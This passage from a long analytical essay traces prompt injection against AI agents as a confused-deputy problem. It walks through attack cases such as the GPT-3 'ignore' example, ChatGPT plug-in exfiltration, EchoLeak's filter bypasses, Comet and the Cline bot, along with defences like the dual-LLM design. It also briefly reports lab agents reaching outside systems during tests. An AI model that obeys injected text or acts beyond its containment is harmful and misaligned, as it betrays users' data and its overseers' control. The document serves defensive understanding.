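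| Google's metadata service | 2012, for SSRF in general | None known | About 2013 |
| Outside access to AWS accounts | Mid-2010s at the latest | None known | Still optional |

Java is the hardest to classify. Its designers adopted stack inspection in the late 1990s to stop confused deputies, well before the attacks of 2012, so the rule arguably came first. The table gives the date when Java began prompting users before running unsigned applets, because shortcuts and careless vouching in the library had left users exposed until then.

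The date of the fix for Amazon's metadata service depends on whether an optional protection counts. Amazon released IMDSv2 within months of the Capital One breach, but took almost five years to make it the default even for new types of server.

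## How a language model becomes a confused deputy

An external ID lets AWS tell which customer an outside company is acting for, but language models have nothing comparable. A model produces text that is likely to follow the text it has received, whoever wrote it. Developers turn a model into an agent by letting its output operate tools such as email, files or a browser. An agent that handles Alice's mail has her authority over the mailbox, and anyone who knows her address can send it text to read.

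### From a message to an action

Suppose Alice asks such an assistant to summarize today's mail. One message, from Mallory, contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward Alice's latest bank statement to Mallory's address. The attack would work like this:

1. The assistant's software puts together a prompt, which is the text the model will continue. It contains the developer's instructions, a description of the tools and Alice's request.
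2. The model responds with a tool call, a line of text in an agreed format that asks for today's messages.
3. An ordinary program recognizes the format, gets the messages using Alice's credentials and adds them to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Alice's request and Mallory's sentence are both in it.
5. The model should now write a summary. If Mallory's sentence has enough influence, the model instead writes a tool call that forwards the bank statement.
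6. The program recognizes the format and sends the message with Alice's credentials.

This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should only have processed. The injection is indirect when the text is in a third party's email, web page or file, as it is here.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) gives a simple example of a tool call, which consists of the word "action", the name of a tool and some search terms. He wrote a program of a few dozen lines to handle such calls. Developers can easily filter out emails that contain text in this format, but Mallory can get around the filter with an ordinary English sentence that leads the model to write the call.

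Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the model's choice of action in one line:

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

Here f is the model and a_t is the action at step t, either a tool call or a message to the user. The symbol ~ means that the action is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on everything after the bar: the user's prompt p, the record Tr of earlier actions and their results, and the memory M that the agent keeps between sessions. Mallory's sentence enters through Tr, in the result of fetching the mail. If the agent saves the sentence, it will also be in M the next time Alice uses the assistant. Developers can train a model to favour p, but this only changes the probabilities and does not add a check that Mallory's sentence has to pass.

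Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, call this mixing of sources "context flattening". Developers can label outside text, but the label is just more text in the same sequence. *Agentic AI and Security*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives the example of a note saying that the text is "for information only".

The mail server cannot catch the error either, because it receives valid credentials and a properly formed request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure involving two agents. A user asks one agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains a request for payment. The agent forwards that request to a second agent that handles finance, without the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's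 message caused the call.

Alice may not notice anything, since the assistant can still write her summary afterwards. Lan and colleagues tested this by asking an agent to summarize a web page. The page's description, which browsers do not display, contained an instruction to send a secret key to the attacker's address. The attack succeeded in about 89 percent of 480 runs, and 95 percent of the successful attacks got past checks on the agent's final answer. The success rate is weak evidence about commercial assistants, because the researchers used a small model and placed the secret directly in its prompt. The finding about final answers is more general, because a check on the answer alone cannot detect what the agent did with its tools.

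### The warnings of 2022

On 3 May 2022, the AI security company Preamble privately told OpenAI about an injection vulnerability in its model GPT-3. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble kept the report private until 22 September. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), written for the security company NCC Group, gives the same order of events and credits the report to Jon Cefalu.

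The public learned of the problem from other people. On 13 May 2022, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to something like SQL injection, which the user called "a prompt-injection attack". Few people seem to have noticed. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted working examples. In one, he asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and write "Haha pwned!!" instead, and GPT-3 followed it.

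The next day, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He later learned of the earlier tweet, and Willison (2025) credits its author with coining the term. In the 2022 post, he explained that the trick mattered because companies were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed, so any customer could replace the instructions. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied two forms of the attack on GPT-3: goal hijacking, which changes the model's task, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal the developer's instructions.

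The first known victim appeared three days after Willison's post. A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. People soon got it to accuse a senator of being the Zodiac Killer and to announce that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The AI Incident Database lists the case. The harm amounted to embarrassment, but the bot was a minor confused deputy because it had the authority to post from the company's account and strangers decided what it posted.

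### Instructions from third parties

In all these attacks, the attacker typed the text that went to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues considered an attacker who never used the application and only left text where someone else's assistant would read it. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this kind of attack.

The researchers built a mock assistant, using OpenAI's models text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, that could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up addresses and keep notes. They supplied all the emails and web pages, and the assistant could not reach any real system. In one test, an email made the assistant read the user's address book and send the same text to the contacts. The Melissa virus spread the same way in 1999, but it needed a Word macro. In another test, the assistant saved part of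 an attacker's instruction in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read those notes, and then it followed the instruction again.

The researchers also tested two real products, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser, so they opened pages containing invisible instructions on their own computers. Bing Chat then tried to get users to reveal their real names, recommended fraudulent links and gave false summaries of what it had found. GitHub Copilot suggests code to programmers. Injections in a software package could influence its suggestions, but they worked much less well inside larger programs.

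Greshake and colleagues showed that the attacks were possible, but did not measure how often any of them succeeded. They say this would be hard for long conversations, though their prompts often worked on the first attempt. To avoid harming other users, they put no instructions on public websites. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, and conceded that it was a "grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could steer these models.

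### ChatGPT plug-ins

Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code. On 25 April 2023, Willison applied Hardy's term "confused deputy" to a language model, the earliest such use among the works discussed here. He used it for the form of prompt injection he considered most dangerous, in which someone emails an assistant an instruction to delete all of its owner's mail.

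OpenAI had begun to let ChatGPT use other companies' services through plug-ins. In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that one plug-in could lead ChatGPT to misuse another. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of such an attack taking private data. Rehberger asked ChatGPT to open a web page with a plug-in called WebPilot. The page contained instructions to find his latest email through a second plug-in, Zapier, which had permission to read his Gmail account. ChatGPT summarized the email, added the summary to the end of a web address and opened that address with WebPilot, which sent the summary to the site's owner.

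Rehberger called this "Cross Plugin Request Forgery", after the forged requests that web pages send through browsers. The comparison is close, since in both cases a page the user visits exploits the user's authority with another service. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes ChatGPT as the confused deputy and credits Willison with discussing the idea earlier. Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm such actions while logged in to Zapier. A confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because the attacker could have included text telling ChatGPT to open it.

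OpenAI added guidance on user confirmation for plug-ins but, according to Rehberger, did not enforce it. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he complained that the company kept adding vulnerable plug-ins to its store, citing Chat with Code as an example. Soon afterwards, a user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had created an entry in a GitHub project without being asked, apparently by accident and without an attacker. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* records that OpenAI withdrew the plug-in a few hours after the story reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers.

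Rehberger's demonstrations disclosed vulnerabilities and had no known victims. A public warning about agents therefore existed by spring 2023, before the attacks that had victims and when few people had given a language model access to their mail.

### Two ways to confuse an agent

People use "confused deputy" for two different failures of agents. In one, a user gets something that the agent may access but the user may not. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks a company's assistant to list everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the assistant does because it also performs administrative tasks. They define the failure by two conditions:

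(s_user, s_target) ∉ R and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

R is the set of permissions, and each pair in R means that one party may access another. The formula means that the user lacks permission to access the target, but the agent has it. If the agent accesses the target at the user's request, it has acted as a confused deputy. At Tymshare, the user lacked permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler had it.

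In the other failure, the user is honest and a third party's text redirects the agent, as Mallory's email did. Siu and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and define it separately. It occurs when both of these conditions hold:

- A source that the system has not authenticated supplied an instruction that led to the action (s ∉ S_auth for some source s).
- The action does not serve the user's task (H_a = 0).

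The function H_a returns 1 if an action serves the user's objective and 0 if it does not. The second condition is necessary because people often want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. If Alice asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but she has asked the assistant to follow it. Forwarding her bank statement does not serve her request for a summary, so Mallory's email meets both conditions.

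One of their examples is hard to fit into this definition. Alice tells the assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. Siu and colleagues consider this a violation because only Alice should choose the card, but they also say the purchase serves her task and so does not meet their definition of indirect prompt injection. The example shows how much depends on H_a, because an action can serve the user's overall task even when a stranger has chosen an important detail. Siu and colleagues present H_a as an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

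They reserve the term "confused deputy" for the salary case. Others, including Lan and colleagues, apply it to the mail case. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) does too, and describes the mail case this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Both failures fit the general meaning of the term, and the mail case resembles the forged requests that browsers sent with Alice's cookie.

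A permission check stops only one of the two failures. If the software checks whether the employee may read the personnel database, it will refuse the request for salaries. But Alice may forward her own mail, so a check of her permissions will still let the software send Mallory the bank statement.

Lan and colleagues also distinguish a traditional confused deputy, which is unsure which principal it serves, from an agent, which is unsure what its principal intended. The distinction fits many cases, but it is partly a matter of wording. If the assistant had tracked that the instruction came from Mallory, it could have ignored it without knowing much about Alice's intentions.

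### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection. Suppose a site looks up customers by taking the name a visitor types and inserting it into a database command. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early and add a second command, such as one that deletes the customer table. The standard remedy is a parameterized query. The site writes the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately, so the database cannot treat any part of the name as a command.

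In September 2022, Willison hoped that language models could take instructions through one input and data through another. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had separate inputs but still followed instructions that appeared in the data. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". He quoted the programmer @glyph, who argued that SQL injection is a mistake in syntax that a programmer can correct, while prompts have no formal syntax. By April 2023, Willison thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with existing models.

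The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further on 8 December 2025 and warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection was dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, observed that security professionals with experience of websites tended to assume that the two were the same kind of problem, and so to expect the same kind of solution.

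David C notes that in both SQL injection and prompt injection, an attacker supplies data that a system treats as an instruction. In his example, a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. A parameterized query enforces a database's distinction between commands and data, but a language model has no such distinction to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritize certain text, or mark which parts are data, but David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not have.

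He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. He argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

This argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, and David C writes only that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". A model that resists nearly all attacks is conceivable, but Willison argued in 2022 that nearly all is not good enough in security, because attackers can keep trying, in any human language, until something gets through. Developers who have tested one model thoroughly must also test again when a new version replaces it.

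David C worries most that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. By his account, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and he says the flaw is now rare in websites. This is one expert's summary, given without figures, but it matches the pattern of forged requests and Office macros, where defaults changed long after the first warnings. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches if they do so without accounting for prompt injection.

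### The case for an ordinary authorization failure

The security company Quarkslab takes nearly the opposite view, that the confused-deputy problem "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". It built a mock medical assistant with a tool that fetches records by patient number. Patient 1 could get patient 2's records just by asking for them.

Quarkslab then added a line to the model's instructions that limited it to the logged-in patient's records. The direct request now failed, but John could still get the records by submitting a web page with a hidden note that asked for them. Quarkslab next changed the tool to compare the requested patient number with the logged-in patient's and refuse if they differed. This check stopped the attack even when Quarkslab restored the model's original, weaker instructions. An even shorter version of the fix took no number from the model and always fetched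 the logged-in patient's records.

This is strong evidence for the salary case, which it closely resembles. John doesn't have permission to access patient 2's records but the tool does, so checking John's permissions blocks the request whatever the model does. The demonstration is weaker evidence for the case of Mallory's email. If a web page told the assistant to send John's own records to a stranger, the tool would fetch them because John was logged in. A separate rule would have to stop the assistant from sending them.

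Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, also treats prompt injection as an old problem. Its *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), published six days before David C's article, places prompt injection in the "never-ending story" of systems that mistake data for code. By contrast, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) describes traditional security frameworks as "ill-equipped" for the weaknesses of agents.

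*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists three ways in which agents differ from the programs that Hardy had in mind, and they are not equally new:

- The authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services. This was already true of the chains of programs that defeated Tymshare's two-position switch.
- The attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email and not as an explicit command. Rajani and colleagues had already analysed attacks of this kind in 2016.
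- The decision about what to do depends on the wording of the prompt and on chance. Hardy's compiler did the same thing every time, and a person could find its flaw by tracing the permissions on paper. Nobody can trace a language model's decision in this way.

The third difference supports David C, but he slightly overstates the contrast with ordinary confused deputies. Even capabilities do not stop an attacker who supplies only data, as Mallory does. Tracking the data can stop such an attacker, but someone then has to decide which influences are legitimate. For an agent that summarizes mail, someone would have to decide this for nearly every sentence it reads.

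The categories of attack are still changing. In August 2026, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that an attack he had written about was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed a malicious instruction. The attacker had exploited the environment the agent was working in, so Willison called it a "confused environment attack".

### What each view means for defence

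A developer who accepts Quarkslab's view will look for the missing check and add it to the tool. The agent should act with the permissions of the person it is serving, and where possible the model should not choose the values that determine whose data a tool returns. Once the check is in place, the developer can consider that flaw fixed.

David C argues that developers should assume an attacker can sometimes control the model, and should ask what the worst result would be if the attacker had direct access to its tools. Ordinary software should limit what those tools can do. He also recommends logging tool calls, since failed ones may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. Lists of forbidden phrases will not help much, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. If the remaining risk is too great, he says, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

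Both views put the decisive limit outside the model, so they differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. They disagree about whether any risk remains once that limit is in place. A correct permission check leaves very little risk from the employee who wants to see salaries, but guarding against Mallory's email requires the developer to give up something useful. David C quotes a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Rajani and colleagues' fuller design works similarly. Under the simple rule, Mallory could not get the bank statement, because a stranger has no right to send mail from Alice's account. But once the assistant had read Mallory's message, it could not send a reply for Alice either, even if she asked for one.

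## Attacks on agents in 2025 and 2026 and the changes that followed

In the spring of 2026, attackers asked Meta's support chatbot for other people's Instagram accounts and may have got into as many as 20,225 of them. The chatbot, which served Facebook and Instagram users, answered people who had not logged in and could start a password reset for any account they named. It could have done almost nothing for them if a model's privileges had to drop to the level of whoever wrote its input.

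### Meta's support assistant

Meta introduced the assistant in March 2026, promising help at any hour with problems such as updating a password (Meta, 2026). The product page, Meta's *Customer support*, advertised "Solutions, not just suggestions", including regaining access to a lost account. Users needed this help. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, quotes the security blog The CyberSec Guru as saying that people could spend weeks trying to recover an Instagram account through an automated ticket system.

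Hackers showed their method in a video that spread on the messaging service Telegram. According to Krebs on Security and 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story on 1 June, it went like this:

1. The attacker picked an account and used a VPN, a service that disguises where an internet connection comes from, to appear to be near the owner's home town.
2. The attacker requested a password reset for the account and chose to chat with the assistant.
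3. The attacker gave the account's username and a new email address, asked the assistant to link the two, and promised to send back the code.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address.
5. With that code, the attacker could reset the password and log in.

The code proved only that the attacker could read mail at the address they had just supplied, not that the address belonged to the account's owner.

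Meta explained the cause in letters to state attorneys general. In the letter sent to Nebraska on 5 June, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta's lawyer Amber Hannah wrote that the system should have compared the email address with the one on file and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug in "a separate code path", it sent the reset link anyway. Quarkslab's mock medical assistant had lacked a similar check.

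Hannah also wrote that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". Tymshare's compiler worked properly too. In both cases the requester only had to name the target, and an Instagram username is even easier to find than the name of a billing file.

### Whether the AI was to blame

Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. He criticized Meta for giving a chatbot the ability to "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". But The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls it a prompt injection at its core, because a model cannot reliably distinguish a harmless request from a malicious one.

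Willison has the stronger argument. The attackers asked for something that Meta had built the assistant to do, without hiding an instruction in a document or overriding the developer's instructions. The same words would have been innocent if the account's owner had typed them, so even a model that never followed a stranger's hidden instructions could not have told from the text whether the owner or an attacker was asking. The same failure occurs when an employee gets a company's assistant to list everyone's salaries. A permission check outside the model would have stopped the attack.

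Meta also blamed the missing check. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told The New York Times that some "internal back-end checks failed" and that the AI agent was not the cause. This is a fair account of the bug but a less convincing defence of the product, since Meta chose to let a chatbot that anyone could talk to use that code path. At the launch, the company had said it was "rigorously testing" its new AI systems, a statement that Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) mentions alongside the breach notice. Asking for access to a stranger's account would be an ordinary test of such a system.

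Human support agents have a poor record of verifying callers' identities, although The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* argues that a human agent would have done so. In 2012, the journalist Mat Honan described in WIRED how hackers telephoned Amazon, persuaded its staff to add a new email address to his account, and had a password reset sent there. Amazon then stopped making such changes by phone. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human staff and as easy to trick. The weakness was therefore public knowledge fourteen years before Meta's assistant had it. A chatbot does make it easier to exploit, because an attacker can try many accounts without persuading a new person each time.

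### When it happened and how many accounts it affected

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it, 44 days later. Telegram users may have known of the flaw earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* repeats a 404 Media report that they had been discussing it since March, when the chatbot launched.

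Reports differ on when Meta fixed the problem. The Decoder, relying largely on The CyberSec Guru, says that attackers began taking over prominent accounts on Friday 29 May and that Meta disabled the vulnerable functions that evening. Meta told the attorneys general that it discovered the problem on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. Meta is in a better position to know, but it also benefits from reporting that it acted quickly after the discovery.

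On Monday 1 June, Stone announced that Meta had resolved the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web. Neither report proves the repair had failed, because some owners may have been slow to notice and people selling stolen usernames had reason to exaggerate. The CyberSec Guru also described a second method, through Facebook's recovery process, which it said Meta had not yet fixed.

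Meta's notice to Maine gives the figure of 20,225 users. Meta counted users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. In the Nebraska letter, which covers 37 users, Hannah called the count an upper bound because the owners may have made some of the resets themselves. SecurityWeek reports that the same caution applies to the total. Some coverage instead presented the figure as a minimum. For example, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the first report of the notice, says "at least 20,225".

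Isaac and Tan cite internal Meta documents that give a larger number, roughly 34,000 affected accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The article does not explain what happened to the other 14,000. One likely explanation is that attackers reset those passwords but could not log in because the owners had two-factor authentication. The Decoder says the attack bypassed this protection entirely, but Meta and the hackers who published the video say it did not. The hackers' admission is good evidence because they had a strong incentive to claim otherwise.

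Many of the attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. Krebs on Security reports that hackers valued one group of stolen names at more than half a million dollars. Others wanted an audience and posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, and from the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama account but disputed that the attackers had used this method. The cosmetics chain Sephora and the home-security company SimpliSafe also lost control of their accounts.

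### Whether it was a breach

According to The Decoder, Meta objected to calling this a data breach, saying that nobody had broken into its systems and that users' accounts were secure. The second claim would have been strange when thousands of accounts had been stolen. It also closely matches Meta's statement about a different bug in January, when an outsider caused Instagram to send people unwanted password-reset emails. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Meta as saying then that "there was no breach of our systems" and that accounts remained secure. The Decoder may therefore have applied the January statement to the later incident.

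Meta's wording in June was more careful. Hannah's letter uses the words "incident" and "vulnerability" but never "breach", although Maine's attorney general published the case in the state's list of data breaches. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the attackers had seen. Anyone who got into an account could have read its owner's direct messages, date of birth and contact details.

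The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a breach, which makes little difference to the owner of a stolen account. Nobody needed to enter Meta's database, because Meta's own software changed the accounts on request. A definition that requires an intruder to defeat a system's defences excludes most confused-deputy attacks, starting with the one on Tymshare's billing file.

### What Meta changed

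Meta disabled the recovery tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled every reset link the tool had issued through it. It locked the accounts that attackers might have entered until their owners proved their identity, and told them to choose new passwords. Before bringing the tool back, Meta promised to make it check the email address against the account's existing details. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other services.

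That check fixes the vulnerability, but it also prevents the tool from helping people who have lost access to the email address on file. Meta will have to send them through a slower process or find another way to identify them. The Decoder suggests asking for confirmation on a device the owner has already verified. The CyberSec Guru claims that attackers got past another check, a video selfie, by feeding the owner's public photographs to an AI video generator. If so, a stronger identity check would need to rely on something other than a face.

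According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta decided to "leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords. Days later, it introduced an agent that lets other businesses take bookings and complete transactions through a chatbot. Meta has a reason to keep using support agents, since it says they raised the number of people who recovered hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30 percent in 2025. It has not said how many of those people could have recovered their accounts without automated support.

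### Strangers' text in Microsoft's assistants

The attackers in the Meta case asked for what they wanted in their own chat, but an attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, without using the assistant. Copilot answers an employee's questions from the employee's email, files and chats, so it has the employee's authority to read all of them. It also searches messages from outsiders.

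The security company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in early 2025 and published it that June. An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email told Copilot to find the most sensitive information it had and put it in the address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

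Microsoft had protections against each part of this, and Aim got past them one by one:

- A filter looked for emails that contained instructions to an AI. Aim addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned Copilot.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. It missed links in a less common format.
- The browser would load images only from approved sites. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any address that a visitor gave it.

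The last of these was an older kind of confused deputy, open to server-side request forgery. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said no customer had been affected, which makes EchoLeak a disclosed vulnerability rather than a known incident. Greshake and colleagues had described this kind of attack in February 2023. In August 2024, Johann Rehberger published another way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data after reading a malicious email, though his version required the user to click a link.

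A second disclosure concerned Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Capsule Security found that an outsider could put instructions in the comment field of a public form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. When an agent processed the form, the instructions made it look up customer records and email them to the outsider through Outlook. In Capsule's test, one of Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026 and listed it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21520.

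Software companies have often treated prompt injection as a general limitation of models that nobody can patch. By listing this case, Microsoft instead accepted that a particular product had a flaw. The repair covers only that product, so any other agent that reads forms from the public and can send email may be open to the same attack.

### Perplexity's browser

An agent in a web browser has more authority than an email assistant, since it can act on every site where its user has logged in. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has such an agent. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit and asked Comet to summarize the page. Comet looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail, and posted the address and code in a reply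 to the comment.

Browsers' same-origin policy did not stop the attack, because the agent read Gmail with the user's own access and carried the result back to Reddit. Perplexity released a fix, but Brave found it incomplete.

In March 2026, the security company Zenity published another attack on Comet, this one using a calendar invitation. When a user asked Comet to deal with the invitation, hidden text in it made the agent read files on the user's computer and send their contents to an outside site. If the user had unlocked the password manager 1Password in the browser, the agent could also reach the passwords stored there. Perplexity then blocked the agent from opening local files. Zenity got around the first version of the block by adding to file addresses a prefix that browsers use to display a page's source code, and Perplexity blocked that too.

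Both findings are disclosures, and Perplexity had repaired the file access before Zenity published. Brave had also publicly warned about Perplexity's product months before Zenity's attack became known. Blocking local files is the more useful kind of repair because it removes authority from the agent and does not depend on recognizing a malicious invitation. Such a block can still fail, as it did when Perplexity forbade one way of naming the files and the prefix provided another. Hardy's compiler had already shown this problem with lists of forbidden names.

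### The Cline triage bot

Cline is an AI coding assistant that programmers install on their computers. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where users report problems by opening "issues". In December 2025, the developers set up a bot that used Anthropic's Claude model to read each new issue and reply. The bot could run commands on the temporary machine it ran on, and it accepted text from anyone with a GitHub account.

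The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue's title alone could make the bot run an attacker's code. The bot shared a cache, a store of files that saves time on repeated work, with the automated job that published new versions of Cline. That job had the publishing keys, and the bot did not. An attacker could use the bot to plant files in the cache, wait for the publishing job to load them, and steal the keys.

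Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to get a reply. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline's developers removed the bot within about half an hour. They tried to revoke the exposed keys but revoked the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the key that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate and non-malicious AI agent, on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before the developers withdrew it.

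Warnings came before this incident. In December 2025, Aikido Security had described the same weakness in coding agents that read GitHub issues, and had found it in a Google project. Khan also gave Cline more than five weeks to act on his own report. His publication may not have caused the attack, since he believes someone had already found his test code in a public repository and used it to steal the key. After the attack, Cline replaced its permanent publishing keys with credentials that expire after a single job, so a stolen one soon becomes useless.

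Each component in this attack had defensible authority on its own. A bot that answers questions needs to run some commands, and a job that publishes software needs a key. But the cache connected the bot to the publishing job, and somebody had to notice that connection.

### The dates for agents

| | Type | Public warning | First documented harm | Operator's repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
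| EchoLeak | Disclosure | February 2023 | None known | 2025, before publication |
| Copilot Studio | Disclosure | February 2023 | None known | January 2026 |
| Comet's access to local files | Disclosure | August 2025, for Comet's agent in general | None known | Early 2026 |
| Cline's triage bot | Incident | December 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Meta's support assistant | Incident | 2012, for human support staff | April 2026 | 31 May 2026 |

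The last column gives the date each operator fixed its own product, which is a lower standard than a safer default across the industry. By that standard, Microsoft and Perplexity acted before any known harm, after researchers reported the flaws to them privately. Cline's developers also received a private report but did not act until the report was public. In Meta's case, the people who found the flaw were exploiting it.

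### The laboratories' own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had reached the systems of outside organizations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic's models had entered three organizations' systems during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. These incidents resulted from the agents' own conduct and from failures in the barriers that should have contained them. The agents were not confused deputies, because no attacker had misled them. Both companies paused work and tightened controls. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and postponed its largest training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several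 weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

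## General rules for limiting what agents may do

Microsoft, Perplexity, Cline's developers and Meta each repaired a product after somebody had found a way to attack it. A developer connecting a new agent to email or payments needs a rule to follow before anyone finds an attack. Researchers and companies have proposed several since 2023. These rules assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and most use ordinary software to limit the damage.

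### Two models instead of one

Willison proposed the earliest of these rules on 25 April 2023, in the same post where he applied the term "confused deputy" to assistants. He wanted an assistant that could act on his own email, and programmers were already building such assistants with ChatGPT plug-ins and open-source tools. He was not responding to an attack on real users. The best available defence was to ask the user to approve each action, but he expected people to click "OK" as fast as possible.

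His design divides the assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes requests from the user, Alice, and can use tools, but it never receives text from outsiders. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, passes material between them. If Alice asks for a summary of her latest email, this happens:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name.
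2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller sends the text of the email to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to Alice.

An instruction from Mallory in the email could spoil the summary, but it could not make the system send mail, because only a model without tools receives it. This design uses an old technique called privilege separation, in which designers split a program so that the part that handles input from strangers has little authority.

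Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an agent more complicated to build and worse to use. It fails if a single mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model, or if an attacker persuades the user to paste malicious text into a request.

### CaMeL

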